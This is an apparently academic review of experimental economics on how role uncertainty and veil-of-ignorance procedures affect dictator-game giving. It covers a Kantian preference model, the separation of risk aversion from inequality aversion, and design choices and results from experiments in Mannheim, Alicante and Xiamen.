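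Walkowitz also asked whether each version measures generosity as well as the ordinary game does. Participants completed a separate test of how much they value other people's payoffs, called social value orientation, and could donate to Unicef. In the known-role game, gifts had a correlation of 0.67 with the test and 0.45 with the donation. Under the random-dictator procedure, the correlations were 0.27 and 0.29. He concludes that role uncertainty distorts the measurement. With 32 people in each version, only the drop from 0.67 to 0.27 is unlikely to be due to chance, and only barely. The test itself also uses role uncertainty and pays for randomly chosen decisions, so if those features distorted a measure of generosity, we would expect the test to correlate poorly with the known-role game as well.

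Greiff and colleagues gave a shortened form of the same test to 192 people at the University of Giessen. The test consists of six choices, each from a range of divisions such as (100, 50) to (85, 85), and the answers are converted into an angle. A score near 0 means that someone considers only their own payoff, and 45 means that they value the other person's payoff equally. Everyone took the test under several procedures, in an order that varied between sessions. The 96 people whose known-role choices earned real money averaged 16.46 when they knew their role and 19.49 under the random-dictator procedure. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3 percent of the time.

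This is a small effect. The other 96 participants, who were recipients in the known-role condition and made only hypothetical choices there, scored 16.48 under the same random-dictator procedure, so the two halves of the sample differed by as much as the two procedures did. Comparing each person's scores under both procedures guards against such group differences, but it also showed that individual scores are unstable. They moved up or down by 8.85 points on average, and the rank correlation between the procedures was 0.52, compared with 0.92 when people repeat the same test. The procedure therefore seems to affect how people rank in generosity as well as the average score. Greiff and colleagues suggest treating scores from the random-dictator procedure as an approximate upper limit.

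Herne, Hietanen and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of role awareness, empathy induction and trait empathy*, studied what makes people more generous. They recruited 186 people in Finland and collected 131 divisions of €16, 55 from people who knew they were dictators and 76 from people who chose before the roles were drawn. Role uncertainty increased giving, most of all among people who had scored low on questionnaires about their concern for others' feelings. The researchers had expected role uncertainty to work by drawing attention to both roles. They also asked some participants to write down how the recipient would feel about different amounts, which should draw attention to the recipient even more directly, but this had no detectable effect.

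Mesa-Vázquez and colleagues asked 88 students in Seville to divide €10 eleven times, once for each probability from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Half of the students were shown the probability that their choice would count. The others were shown the probability that they would be the recipient and their choice would not count. In both groups, students gave less as their choice became more likely to count. Gifts averaged €3.69 in the first group and €4.89 in the second, although both groups faced the same odds, described in different words.

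That difference of €1.20 is about as large as the one Walkowitz found between the known-role game and the random-dictator procedure. Mesa-Vázquez and colleagues attribute it to a weaker feeling of owning the money among people who think of themselves as recipients. Their evidence on probability is harder to interpret. A participant who sees eleven probabilities side by side may assume that the experimenter wants eleven different answers. It is also unclear whether participants respond to the lower chance that their choice will count or to the higher chance that they will be the recipient, since the two always change together.

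These results do not show how common the effect is. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe cite wider surveys in which some comparisons find little or no difference, and Walkowitz mentions a trust game in which playing both roles made people less trusting and less likely to reciprocate. In dictator games, however, the differences that do appear tend to be towards generosity. Role uncertainty may therefore have slightly raised some well-known averages for giving, including that of the large Spanish study, which also drew roles late.

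### A Kantian explanation

Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe try to explain the effect with a preference that outcome-based models leave out. They propose that people care about their own money and about payoff gaps, but also ask what would happen to them if everyone acted as they do. They call this a Kantian concern, after Kant's principle that we should act only on rules we could want everyone to follow. Dictators who think only about being the dictator have little reason to ask this question, but telling people that they might have been the recipient brings it to mind.

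In their game, the active player is better off than the passive player from the start. The active player can leave the payoffs alone or take a selfish option, which gives them a gain of G and costs the passive player L. The selfish option therefore widens the gap by G + L. Someone who does not think about role reversal takes it if

G ≥ β(G + L)

Someone who does think about it also imagines a world in which their partner makes the same choice. In that world, they would lose L whenever they were the passive player. If κ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight they give to this thought, they take the selfish option only if

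G − κL ≥ β(G + L)

For example, in one of the experiment's choices, the active player could take €6.25 and leave the passive player €6.00, or take €7.50 and leave €2.50. In the experiment's units of 2.5 cents, G is 50 and L is 140. With neutral wording, the researchers estimated an average β of 0.203 and an average κ of 0.223. For an active player with these values, the right-hand side of both conditions is about 39, and the left-hand side is 50 without the Kantian concern and about 19 with it. This player takes €7.50 when the instructions simply name them as the decision-maker, and €6.25 when the instructions mention that the roles could have been reversed.

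By the same reasoning, a Kantian dividing the 12-unit pot under the random-dictator procedure chooses (4, 4) if β > (2 − κ)/3, because moving away from (4, 4) gains the dictator 2 units for each unit the recipient loses. This threshold is the familiar 2/3 with no Kantian concern (κ = 0) and falls to 1/3 at the maximum, κ = 1. Someone who does not mind being behind has the same threshold of 1/3 behind the veil, since a complete Kantian treats the random-dictator procedure as if it were the veil procedure, imagining a risk that they do not actually face. With a κ of about 0.2, the threshold falls only to about 0.6, so the Kantian explanation implies a small effect in this pot. It implies a larger effect when a selfish choice takes much more from the other person than it gives the chooser, as in most of the choices that Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe used.

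Their experiment had 453 participants in Toulouse, who each made two sets of 20 such choices. Some people made the first set as known decision-makers and the second under the random-dictator procedure, while others made both sets under the random-dictator procedure. Half of the sets used neutral labels, and the other half described the selfish option as selling a defective item to a buyer. These are the results in the version of November 2025:

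| Wording | Selfish choices with known roles | Reduction, same people | Reduction, different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 44.3% | 15.3 points | 7.3 points |
| Market | 58.4% | 18.7 points | 18.8 points |

In the comparison within the same people, participants always made the known-role choices first, so fatigue, practice or a wish to seem less greedy the second time could have contributed to the effect. The comparison between different people avoids this problem. It confirms the effect with market wording, but with neutral wording the reduction halves and is only weakly significant. Some choices also changed from generous to selfish when the instructions mentioned role reversal. For each of these, 2.8 choices changed as predicted with neutral wording, and 4 did with market wording.

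The estimated Kantian weight was nearly the same with neutral labels (0.223) and market labels (0.204), but β, which measures dislike of being ahead, fell from 0.203 to 0.106. The researchers conclude that market language weakens people's concern about being ahead and leaves their moral concern roughly intact. When they allowed for two types of people, a little over half of the sample minded being ahead and had a weak Kantian concern. The rest had a stronger Kantian concern and no measurable dislike of being ahead.

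A positive κ does not prove Kantian reasoning. The researchers assume that nobody considers role reversal when their role is known, so anything that makes people less selfish under the random-dictator procedure is counted in the estimate of κ. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. As Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe point out in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, people who know their role may still reflect that chance gave it to them. If many participants did so, and the Kantian account is right, the true κ would be larger than the estimate.

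### Other reasons for the difference

A simpler possible explanation is that giving costs less on average when the decision may not take effect. Greiff and colleagues suggest that some people enjoy expressing generosity. A known dictator who gives away 2 units loses both, but under the random-dictator procedure the same choice costs only 1 unit on average. If the enjoyment comes from making the choice, whatever the result, some people will give only when the expected cost is lower. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe describe an experiment by Daniel Chen and Martin Schonger that supports this idea. Participants sealed their donations in envelopes, the experimenters shredded some of the envelopes, and people donated more when their decision was less likely to take effect.

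Walkowitz's results, however, suggest that a one-in-two chance that a decision will count is not enough to make people generous. When he paid only half the pairs, dictators who knew their role gave slightly less than in the ordinary game. His figures allow for an increase of at most about 73 cents, whereas the random-dictator procedure raised gifts by €1.12. Decisions had the same chance of counting in both versions, yet gifts differed by €1.34, which is about 2.6 standard errors based on the standard deviations he reports. Reducing the chance to one in four did not increase gifts either. This is the best evidence that the prospect of being the recipient matters in itself, though it depends heavily on the single session with 32 people.

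Even if role reversal matters, Kantian reasoning is only one possible reason why. People might give more because they expect their partner, who faces the same decision, to be generous too. They might also believe, without quite admitting it, that their own generosity will make their partner generous, which psychologists call magical thinking. In the model, this false belief affects choices in much the same way as the Kantian concern, and Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe accept that their design cannot rule it out. They point to an earlier study by Boris van Leeuwen and Alger in which the Kantian term improved predictions even after accounting for what participants expected others to do. A preference for equal chances over equal payoffs is a less likely explanation, since Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe show that it would produce the observed switches only in people who like having less than their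 partner.

A useful next experiment would have every participant choose once, with a one-in-two chance that the choice counts. The instructions would attribute that chance to a draw of roles for some participants and to a draw of which pairs get paid for others, and nothing else would differ. The experiment would also ask participants what they expect their partners to do. If the effect persisted among those who expected selfish partners, reciprocity and magical thinking would seem less plausible, and the Kantian account would seem more plausible.

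### Matching the procedure to the question

To learn how much people share when they can keep everything, an experimenter should tell them their role before they decide. If the budget is tight, Walkowitz's results suggest paying for one of two decisions. Average gifts stayed about the same under that method and still correlated strongly with social value orientation. Paying only half the pairs also left average gifts about the same, but gifts no longer correlated with donations. Drawing roles after the decisions requires fewer participants but risks overstating their generosity. Iriberri and Rey-Biel, as well as Mesa-Vázquez and colleagues, advise against it for measuring social preferences.

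The random-dictator procedure is also unsuitable for finding out what people think is fair when they cannot favour themselves, because it still lets them do so. A selfish person keeps all 12 units for the same reason as in the known-role game. Only the veil procedure can give choosers either share of the division they choose, but this means their attitude to risk also affects the choice. When their division is certain to count, the Kantian concern adds nothing, because they already have an equal chance of being in either position.

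Choices made with known roles and choices made behind the veil complement each other in estimating the parameters of Fehr and Schmidt's model. The choices of someone who knows they are the dictator depend only on β, the dislike of being ahead. If the person is risk-neutral, their veiled choices depend on the sum of β and α, the dislike of being behind, so an experimenter who has only veiled choices cannot estimate the two separately.

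The random-dictator procedure is the right choice for studying role reversal itself, as the Toulouse experiment did. The comparison group should then be dictators who know their role and whose decisions have the same chance of counting. Neither the Toulouse experiment nor most of the others included such a group.

The mixed design suits an experimenter who needs veiled choices from a small number of people. Any choice compared with these, whether in a known-role game or a gamble involving no one else, should then also have a one-in-two chance of being paid. Otherwise the experimenter may mistake the effect of unequal chances of payment for an effect of the veil.

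## Setting the pot, the price of transfer and the risk task

An experimenter using the veil procedure must decide what participants will divide. With this procedure, the experimenter would learn almost nothing by giving them a fixed sum, such as €12, to split in any way they like.

Every division of a fixed €12 gives the chooser an average payoff of €6. (12, 0) is a coin toss between €12 and nothing, (8, 4) is a toss between €8 and €4, and (6, 6) is €6 for certain. Moving towards the equal split reduces the chooser's risk without changing the average, so anyone who is even slightly risk averse picks (6, 6), whether or not they care what happens to the other person. A maximin chooser and an inequality-averse chooser pick it too. Someone who is selfish and risk neutral, or who cares only about efficiency, has no reason to prefer one division to another and might pick (6, 6) because it looks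 tidy. If 90 percent of participants split the money equally, the experimenter still can't tell whether they wanted equality or wanted to avoid risk.

### Putting a price on equality

Hörisch's 12-unit pot avoids this problem because transfers destroy money, so a chooser has to pay for safety and for equality. Let x be the payoff of the worse-paid position, y the payoff of the better-paid position and z what the better-paid position holds before any transfer. If q is the price of transfer, the possible divisions satisfy

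qx + y = z

In Hörisch's pot, q = 2 and z = 12. An equal split gives each person z/(q + 1) = 4 units, so removing all risk lowers the chooser's average payoff from 6 units to 4.

How much safety a selfish person buys depends on how risk averse they are. Economists often describe risk aversion with a single number, ρ (rho), the coefficient of relative risk aversion. The utility of an amount m is m^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), or the logarithm of m when ρ is 1. A risk-neutral person has a ρ of 0, and the chooser with square-root utility in Harsanyi's argument has a ρ of 0.5.

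Behind the veil, the chooser has an even chance of x and of y. Raising x by a small amount costs q times as much y, so the chooser keeps transferring until the extra utility from x equals q times the utility lost from y. With this formula, an extra euro adds m^(−ρ) to the utility of someone who has m, which gives

x^(−ρ) = q · y^(−ρ), and therefore y/x = q^(1/ρ)

The table applies this to the 12-unit pot. To illustrate ρ, the second column shows the sure amount that each person would value the same as a coin toss between €5 and €20.

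| ρ | Sure amount as good as the toss | y/x | Division a selfish person picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €12.50 | no limit | (12, 0) |
| 0.5 | €11.25 | 4 | (8, 2) |
| 1 | €10.00 | 2 | (6, 3) |
| 2 | €8.00 | 1.41 | about (5, 3.5) |
| 5 | €5.94 | 1.15 | about (4.4, 3.8) |
| Infinite | €5.00 | 1 | (4, 4) |

Values of ρ around 1 are common. Heufer, Shachat and Xu (2022), in *Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance*, estimated a median ρ of 1.04 from the gambles of students at Xiamen University. A completely selfish person with that ρ would transfer about half of the 12 units, which an observer could easily mistake for generosity.

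In theory, only someone with an infinite ρ picks (4, 4), though a ρ of about 4 is enough with Hörisch's whole units. A risk-neutral person also picks (4, 4) if their α and β, which measure dislike of being behind and ahead in Fehr and Schmidt's model, add up to more than 1/3. We therefore can't tell from a single choice of (4, 4) or (6, 3) whether the chooser is cautious, dislikes gaps, or both. Changing the price alone doesn't separate the two motives, because a higher price discourages both cautious and inequality-averse people.

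### The risk task

The risk task helps separate the motives by showing what the same person would choose if the other person were not there. Participants face the same divisions and the same draw, but the experimenter keeps the other share. Someone who picks (8, 2) has an even chance of receiving 8 units or 2, as they do behind the veil. Concern for a stranger cannot affect this choice, so we can use it as a baseline.

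Suppose a participant picks (8, 2) in the risk task. If they pick (6, 3) behind the veil, they have given the worse position one more unit than their own caution explains, and we can infer a taste for equality. If they pick (10, 1), they have accepted a bigger gamble than they want for themselves and raised the total from 10 units to 11, so we infer a taste for efficiency. If they pick (8, 2) again, the presence of another person has made no difference, and Heufer and colleagues call them egoists.

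This reasoning works only if the two tasks are identical from the chooser's point of view. *Social preferences and expected utility* (2023) gives a general version, matching a two-person game to a one-person decision so closely that any difference in someone's preferences between the two must come from social preferences. It also shows that if someone's choices follow expected utility in both problems, their social preferences can take only certain forms. An experimenter who fits expected utility to both tasks therefore rules out some kinds of concern for others in advance.

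The veil and risk tasks often differ in small ways. Hörisch described the roles as participants A and B in the veil instructions, but used an even or odd roll of a die in the risk instructions because it was easier to understand. Part of any gap between the tasks in her data could come from this wording. Heufer and colleagues used the labels "High" and "Low" in both tasks, which is safer, but their payment rules differed. They paid each participant for one randomly selected decision out of 80. A selected risk decision always counted, but for a selected veil decision the computer drew whether to carry out the participant's choice or their partner's. A veil choice was therefore half as likely to count as a risk choice, which could also explain part of a gap.

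A positive gap can come from envy rather than kindness. A risk-neutral person with an α of 0.4 and a β of 0 dislikes being behind but doesn't mind being ahead. They pick (12, 0) in the risk task but (4, 4) behind the veil, because they dislike getting nothing while a stranger gets 12. As a known dictator they would keep everything. Distinguishing envy from concern for the worse off therefore requires the known-role game as well.

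The gap can also be too small because a participant's choice in the risk task is already at a limit. Someone who picks (4, 4) there can't show a taste for equality behind the veil, and someone who picks (12, 0) can't show a taste for efficiency. This is another reason to avoid a fixed pot, since every risk-averse person would already choose the equal split in the risk task. With a price of 2 or more, few people choose complete safety, but risk-neutral and risk-loving people all choose (12, 0). Hörisch considered identifying the risk lovers by adding a risk task in which transfers gain value, but decided against it because she expected to find few.

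### One budget or many

Hörisch used a single budget, and so a single price of transfer. Each participant made one choice per task and received money for both, and a session lasted about an hour. This design can test whether people on average move towards equality at that price, but not whether they would still do so if equality cost more. It also gives very little information about any individual.

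Heufer and colleagues had each participant choose an allocation from each of 40 budgets in each task, combining prices from 1 to 5 with eight values of z between 50 and 260. They then estimated each person's ρ in the risk task and again behind the veil. For example, someone who divides the 12-unit pot (8, 2) in the risk task and (6, 3) behind the veil has a ρ of 0.5 in the first and 1 in the second. The ρ estimated behind the veil mixes caution with social preferences, but the difference between the two estimates makes the gaps between choices comparable across budgets.

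With several prices, an experimenter can also check whether participants treat the odds as even. If someone feels lucky and gives the worse draw only a fraction w of the weight they give the better one, their selfish choice is y/x = (q/w)^(1/ρ). At a price of 2, someone with w = 0.5 and ρ = 1 chooses a ratio of 4, and so does someone with ρ = 0.5 who treats the odds as even (w = 1). At a price of 4, the first person's ratio rises to 8 and the second's to 16, so the experimenter needs a second budget to distinguish them.

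Presenting many budgets can tire participants and weaken their incentives. The sessions in Xiamen lasted around 100 minutes, and each decision had a one-in-80 chance of being the one that counted. Some participants followed a simple habit, such as giving the worse position the same percentage every time. Heufer and colleagues had to exclude 28 of their 92 participants from the estimates of ρ, 22 of them because their choices varied too little. Their participants moved a slider that showed percentages, which may have encouraged such habits.

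### The same people or different people

If different people do the risk task and the dictator game behind the veil, the experimenter can compare only averages. Frignani and Ponti (2012) used this design in *Risk versus Social Preferences under the Veil of Ignorance* and concluded that risk aversion alone could explain choices behind the veil. But suppose four people in ten give the worse position 2 units more behind the veil than in the risk task, four give 2 units less and two give the same amount. The average gap is zero, although most of them care about the stranger's payoff. The experimenter can detect this only by observing both choices from each person.

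Having the same people make both choices also makes the comparison more precise, because it removes the large differences in caution between people. Hörisch found no significant difference when she compared all the veiled choices with all the risk choices as if they came from separate groups (p = 0.203), but she did find one when she compared the two choices of each of the 131 people who did both (p = 0.037).

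An experimenter can need far fewer participants if each person does both tasks. Suppose that choices in each task have a standard deviation of 3 units, that one person's two choices have a correlation of 0.5, and that the experimenter wants an 80 percent chance of detecting an average gap of 1 unit at the 5 percent level. About 71 people are enough if everyone does both tasks. If different people do each task, the experimenter needs about 142 per task, or 284 in all. Detecting a gap of half a unit takes about 280 people with the first design and 1,130 with the second. Anyone who plans to compare men and women, as Hörisch did, needs these numbers for each sex. Classifying individuals requires more decisions per person rather than more people. Even then, if all 92 students in Xiamen had been egoists, a test at the 5 percent level would have wrongly classified four or five of them as having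 a social preference.

When the same people do both tasks, their first choice can influence the second. They may repeat it to seem consistent, or change it because they assume a second task calls for a different answer. In Hörisch's experiment, 83 people did the risk task first and 48 did the veiled choice first, and nobody learned the result of the first task before finishing the second. Neither task showed a significant order effect. Heufer and colleagues reversed the order in half of their sessions and also found no significant effect at the 5 percent level, although one test on the risk choices came close (p = 0.07). A non-significant result with 92 people doesn't rule out a modest effect. The best precaution is to randomise the order for each person, as Hörisch did in some sessions, and to report a comparison using only each person's first task alongside the main result.

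### Checking that participants understand and choose consistently

Participants most need to understand that they may receive the smaller share of their own division. Hörisch tested this by asking, in one of her control questions, how much each person would get if the participant had decided to transfer 6 units and then drawn the recipient's role. The answer is 3 for the participant and 6 for the other person. Anyone who mistakes the veil procedure for the random-dictator procedure will get this question wrong. Hörisch showed and explained the right answers before anyone made a choice.

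With many budgets, the experimenter can also check whether a participant's choices are consistent. Suppose someone faces a price of 1 with z = 110 and picks (90, 20). They could have picked (50, 40) and left 20 units unspent, so they seem to prefer (90, 20). At a price of 3 with z = 170, they pick (50, 40), although (90, 20) would have cost only 150. No stable preference for more money in each position can explain both choices, which violate the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

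Most people commit a few small violations, so researchers measure how serious they are. The usual measure is the critical cost efficiency index, the largest fraction to which all the budgets can be scaled so that the violations disappear. A perfectly consistent person scores 1. In the example, the index is 150/170, or 0.88, which means the person wasted about 12 percent of their budget.

There is no agreed pass mark, and a sensible one depends on the budgets. Heufer and colleagues simulated people who choose at random from the budgets in their experiment but never give the worse position more than the better one. A pass mark of 0.80 would let through 53 percent of these random choosers, and a pass mark of 0.90 only 7 percent. Behind the veil, 84 percent of the real participants reached 0.90. The check is weaker when there are few budgets. In an earlier dictator experiment by the economists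 James Andreoni and John Miller, which used eight budgets, 37 percent of random choosers would have scored at least 0.95.

A high score doesn't prove careful thought, because someone who always gives the worse position the same percentage never violates GARP. Experimenters can also look for choices that are worse in every respect than an available alternative. *I Choose For You* (Agranov, Echenique and Saito, 2026), an online study of choices for oneself and for others, excluded 33 of its 300 participants for making at least two such choices. Hörisch's design can reveal similar mistakes, since participants could pass on more than 8 units, which lowers the total and makes the division unequal again. Heufer and colleagues prevented such choices, which makes the data cleaner but hides some confusion.

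### Predicting the veiled choice

Kariv and Zame (2008), in *Piercing the Veil of Ignorance*, prove that, under certain assumptions, a person's preferences between personal gambles and between divisions with known roles together determine their preferences behind the veil. In principle, an experimenter could therefore run only the risk task and the known-role game and calculate the person's choice behind the veil.

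The calculation relies on what they call a selfish equivalent. For any division, this is the amount that the chooser would like equally well if they received it and the other person got nothing. Take someone who dislikes being ahead (β = 0.4), doesn't mind being behind (α = 0), and has a square-root utility for gambles. Receiving 4 while the other person also receives 4 is as good to them as receiving 6.67 while the other gets nothing, since 6.67 − 0.4 × 6.67 = 4. Behind the veil, each division becomes a coin toss between two such amounts:

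| Division | Equivalent in the better position | Equivalent in the worse position | Average square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 0) | 12 | 0 | 1.73 |
| (8, 2) | 9.33 | 3.33 | 2.44 |
| (6, 3) | 8 | 5 | 2.53 |
| (4, 4) | 6.67 | 6.67 | 2.58 |

This person should pick (4, 4) behind the veil, although they pick (8, 2) in the risk task and keep everything as a known dictator when the price is 2. If the experimenter offers only that price, they look selfish, and Kariv and Zame show that a person who is selfish at every price should choose the same in the risk task and behind the veil. To find this person's selfish equivalents, the experimenter must also offer cheaper transfers, at which they would share.

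Besides the usual requirements that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, the theorem needs three assumptions:

- The chooser never considers a division worse than both people getting nothing.
- For every division, there is some amount of money that the chooser would like at least as much if they received it and the other person got nothing.
- If the chooser likes each possible result of one gamble at least as much as the matching result of another, they like the whole gamble at least as much.

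Kariv and Zame consider the first two assumptions natural, but the first excludes many people experimenters care about. Anyone with a positive α who gets nothing would rather the other person also got nothing than got 12. Neither the risk task nor the known-role game measures how much such a person would pay to avoid a chance of that result, so the two tasks can't predict their choices behind the veil. The second assumption excludes extreme altruists, and the third excludes people who value a fair draw for its own sake.

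The evidence for the theory is mixed but has improved. Kariv and Zame (2009), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, tested it on participants from UCLA and Yale Law School. Many of the selfish participants chose alike in the risk task and behind the veil, but a substantial number did not. Zame, Tungodden and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Social and Personal Preferences*, extended the theory and ran a new experiment with risky personal choices, riskless social choices and risky social choices. Allowing for participants' errors, they found that a large majority chose consistently with the theory. For researchers studying veiled choices, predicting those choices from the theory is more useful as a check on the risk task than as a replacement for the veil, because it requires many choices at many prices, whereas asking people directly takes one more task.

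### Caution with another person's money

Participants may choose differently in the two tasks for reasons other than a concern for equality. Behind the veil, they gamble with a stranger's payoff as well as their own, and some may feel that they should be more careful with other people's money. Those participants would move towards (4, 4) even if they didn't mind unequal payoffs.

Heufer and colleagues reject this explanation because most studies have found that people are about equally risk averse when choosing for themselves alone and for themselves and someone else together, as long as nobody can lose money. They point out that in those studies both people win or lose together, whereas behind the veil one person's good luck is the other's bad luck. The wider evidence on choosing for others is inconsistent. In *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, Batteux,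 Ferguson and Tunney (2019) combined 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference. When the choice was about financial gains, however, people were less risk averse for others than for themselves. If the same were true behind the veil, choices would shift towards (12, 0), and a positive gap would understate the taste for equality.

Agranov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the most common pattern among the 267 people they analysed was greater risk aversion for a stranger than for themselves. Participants had to give up their own money to provide the stranger with a sure payment or a gamble. In most earlier experiments, choosing for a stranger cost nothing, so people had little reason to answer carefully. The study's own cost-free questions understated how many people were more cautious for the stranger. Its results are probably the better guide to choices behind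 the veil, because those choices also affect the chooser's own money. If so, some of what looks like a preference for equality is caution on the stranger's behalf.

The bias may also depend on the person. *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making* reports that risk-averse people took more risks for a stranger than for themselves, while risk-seeking people took fewer. Behind the veil, risk-averse people would then appear to prefer efficiency and risk-seeking people to prefer equality. Hörisch's data fit this pattern, since people who gave less behind the veil than in the risk task were considerably more risk averse than those who gave more. But random error would produce the same pattern, because someone who happens to give unusually much in one task will tend to give less in the other. Hörisch also tested whether people adjusted their choices because they thought they were more or less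 cautious than the average participant, and found no significant effect.

An experimenter can address the objection by adding a task in which the chooser picks a division and a draw gives both people the same share of it. If the choice is (8, 2), both get 8 or both get 2. The stranger faces the same risk as behind the veil, and the average total is the same, but the two people always receive equal amounts. A difference between this task and the risk task would show how people treat risks that a stranger shares. If people gave more to the worse position behind the veil than in this task, caution with the stranger's money could not explain the difference.

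## What the paired experiments found

Economists have compared choices behind the veil with choices in a matching risk task in three paid experiments, and their conclusions seem to conflict. In Mannheim, Hörisch found that people gave more to the worse position behind the veil than in the risk task, and concluded that they care about equality as well as being cautious about risk. In Alicante, Frignani and Ponti (2011), in *Social vs. risk preferences under the veil of ignorance*, found no reliable difference and concluded that caution about risk explains most choices. In Xiamen, Heufer and colleagues found almost identical averages in the two tasks, but many individuals chose differently between them, some leaning towards equality and others towards efficiency.

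The designs differ in several ways at once:

| | Hörisch | Frignani and Ponti | Heufer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 167 | 192 | 92 |
| Who did both tasks | 131 of them | Nobody | Everybody |
| Choices per task | 1 | 24 | 40 |
| Options | One 12-unit pot, price 2 | Four divisions per round | Budgets with prices from 1 to 5 |
| Chance that a veiled choice counts, if its round is paid | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
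| Paid decisions | All | All | One of 80 |
| Average earnings | About €16 | About €12 | 55 yuan (about $9) plus a 10-yuan fee |

The detailed figures for Xiamen come from the 2022 draft of an article that the researchers published in 2025.

### How far the averages move

Hörisch's participants gave away an average of 1.61 of the 12 units when they knew they were the dictator, 3.07 in the risk task and 3.48 behind the veil. The known dictators gave 13 percent of the pot, which is between the 10 and 21 percent that dictators gave in two earlier experiments she cites with the same price of giving.

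The veil therefore more than doubled the amount passed on, but insurance against drawing the worse position can account for most of that increase. In the risk task, 68 percent of participants passed something on even though half of it was lost in the transfer. Participants passed on 3.07 units in the risk task and 3.48 behind the veil, and the extra 0.41 units gave the worse position about 20 cents more.

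Hörisch reports two conflicting tests of that difference. The better one compares each person's two choices (p = 0.037). The other treats the choices as if they came from separate groups of people. It includes the risk choices of 36 people who never chose behind the veil, and it counts everyone else in both groups. The paired result is moderate evidence of a small average shift towards equality.

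In Frignani and Ponti's study, participants picked one of four pairs of payoffs in each of 24 rounds. In one treatment, 72 people knew before choosing whether they would get the larger or the smaller payoff. Another 72 chose behind the veil, and 48 did the risk task. The known-position treatment differed from an ordinary known-role game because people in the worse position also chose, and a draw decided whose choice counted. Its data came from an earlier experiment by Ponti and other colleagues.

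To compare the treatments, the researchers assumed that a person values option k at

u(k) = v(k) − γσ(k) + ε

When positions are known, v is the person's own payoff. Behind the veil and in the risk task, it is the average of the two payoffs. σ is the standard deviation of the two payoffs, which is half the gap between them. ε is a random error, so the model gives the probability of choosing each option. The coefficient γ measures how much a person dislikes a spread between the payoffs. In the risk task, this dislike can only be risk aversion. With known positions it is a distributional concern, and behind the veil it may be both.

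| Treatment | Estimated γ | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Known positions | 0.267 | 0.208 to 0.327 |
| Veil procedure | 0.347 | 0.321 to 0.372 |
| Risk task | 0.316 | 0.286 to 0.347 |

Splitting the 12-unit pot (12, 0) gives an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 6, so its value behind the veil is 6 − 6γ. That is €4.10 with the risk-task estimate of γ and €3.92 with the veil estimate. On this model, knowing that a stranger would get the other share made the riskiest division worth 18 cents less.

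The veil estimate (0.347) is significantly higher than the known-position estimate (p = 0.017) but not significantly higher than the risk estimate (0.316). In the 2012 published version, Frignani and Ponti conclude that we can "simply rely on risk aversion" to explain veiled choices. But the difference between the veil and risk estimates has a confidence interval of roughly −0.01 to 0.07, so the presence of a stranger may have had no effect or may have raised the dislike of spread by more than a fifth. The interval should probably be wider, because the 72 people behind the veil played in only six independent groups, and standard errors calculated from so few groups tend to be too small.

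The known-position data support their conclusion more strongly. For a risk-neutral person with Fehr and Schmidt's preferences, γ behind the veil equals α + β, the sum of the dislike of being behind and the dislike of being ahead. The researchers estimated γ separately for people who knew they would get the larger payoff (0.871) and people who knew they would get the smaller one (0.208). Since σ is half the gap, these correspond to a β of about 0.44 and an α of about 0.10. Adding the 0.316 that caution accounts for in the risk task gives a predicted γ of about 0.86 behind the veil, well over twice the actual estimate. The figure of 0.871 is very imprecise, but even the bottom of its confidence interval implies a γ of almost 0.5. Whatever made people give up money when they knew they would be ahead had little effect when they had an equal chance of either position.

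The Xiamen averages are closer still. Over 40 pairs of matching budgets, participants gave the worse position an average of 30.26 units behind the veil and 30.38 in the risk task. As a share of the total paid out, the average was higher behind the veil, at 27.73 percent compared with 27.34 percent in the risk task. This second difference is significant in one of two tests, but Heufer and colleagues consider it too small to matter.

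The results of the three experiments differ less than their conclusions do. The presence of a stranger raised the average gift by about 13 percent in Mannheim, raised the average dislike of spread by about 10 percent in Alicante, and changed the average allocation by less than half a percent in Xiamen. The single price in Mannheim doesn't seem to explain the larger gap there, because the Xiamen equations for a mid-sized budget also imply an average gap close to zero at a price of 2.

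### How opposite tastes cancel

An average gap near zero can hide people who care about the stranger's payoff in opposite ways. Suppose six participants divide the 12-unit pot in both tasks, and we record how many units each passes on:

| Participant | Risk task | Veil procedure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | +2 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
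| **Average** | **3** | **3** | **0** |

Four of the six change their choice because of the stranger, two towards equality and two towards efficiency, yet both averages are 3.

The two columns differ in spread, with risk choices running from 2 to 4 and veiled choices from 0 to 6. When opposite tastes are unrelated to caution, as in this example, they widen the spread without changing the average. Experimenters who use different people in each task should therefore compare the spreads as well as the averages.

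Frignani and Ponti's individual estimates show no such widening. Behind the veil, 54 percent of people were significantly averse to spread, 40 percent were neutral and 6 percent liked it, compared with 52, 40 and 8 percent in the risk task. These categories are coarse, and 24 choices estimate each person's taste only roughly, so moderate tastes in opposite directions could still be present. The range of estimates did widen in Xiamen, where Heufer and colleagues estimated ρ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, for 64 people. The middle 90 percent of estimates ran from 0.44 to 2.16 in the risk task and from 0.44 to 2.92 behind the veil.

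### Sorting individuals

To see who cared about the stranger, Heufer and colleagues tested whether the average gap between each person's 40 veiled choices and the matching risk choices differed from zero. The gap was reliably positive for 24 participants, who leaned towards equality, and reliably negative for 17, who leaned towards efficiency. For the other 51 it was indistinguishable from zero. Chance alone would produce only four or five reliable gaps, so most of the 41 must have had a real social preference.

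Some participants' choices were easy to interpret. One allocated very little to the bad outcome in the risk task but divided the money almost equally behind the veil at every price. Another insured heavily in the risk task even when insurance was expensive, then chose unequal divisions behind the veil. A third chose nearly the same amounts in all 40 pairs.

The group of 51 is harder to interpret. Someone who leans towards equality when it costs little money and towards efficiency when it costs a lot may have an average gap of zero. Others may choose too erratically for the test to detect anything. The researchers therefore sorted people again with a revealed-preference method, based on the options each person turned down.

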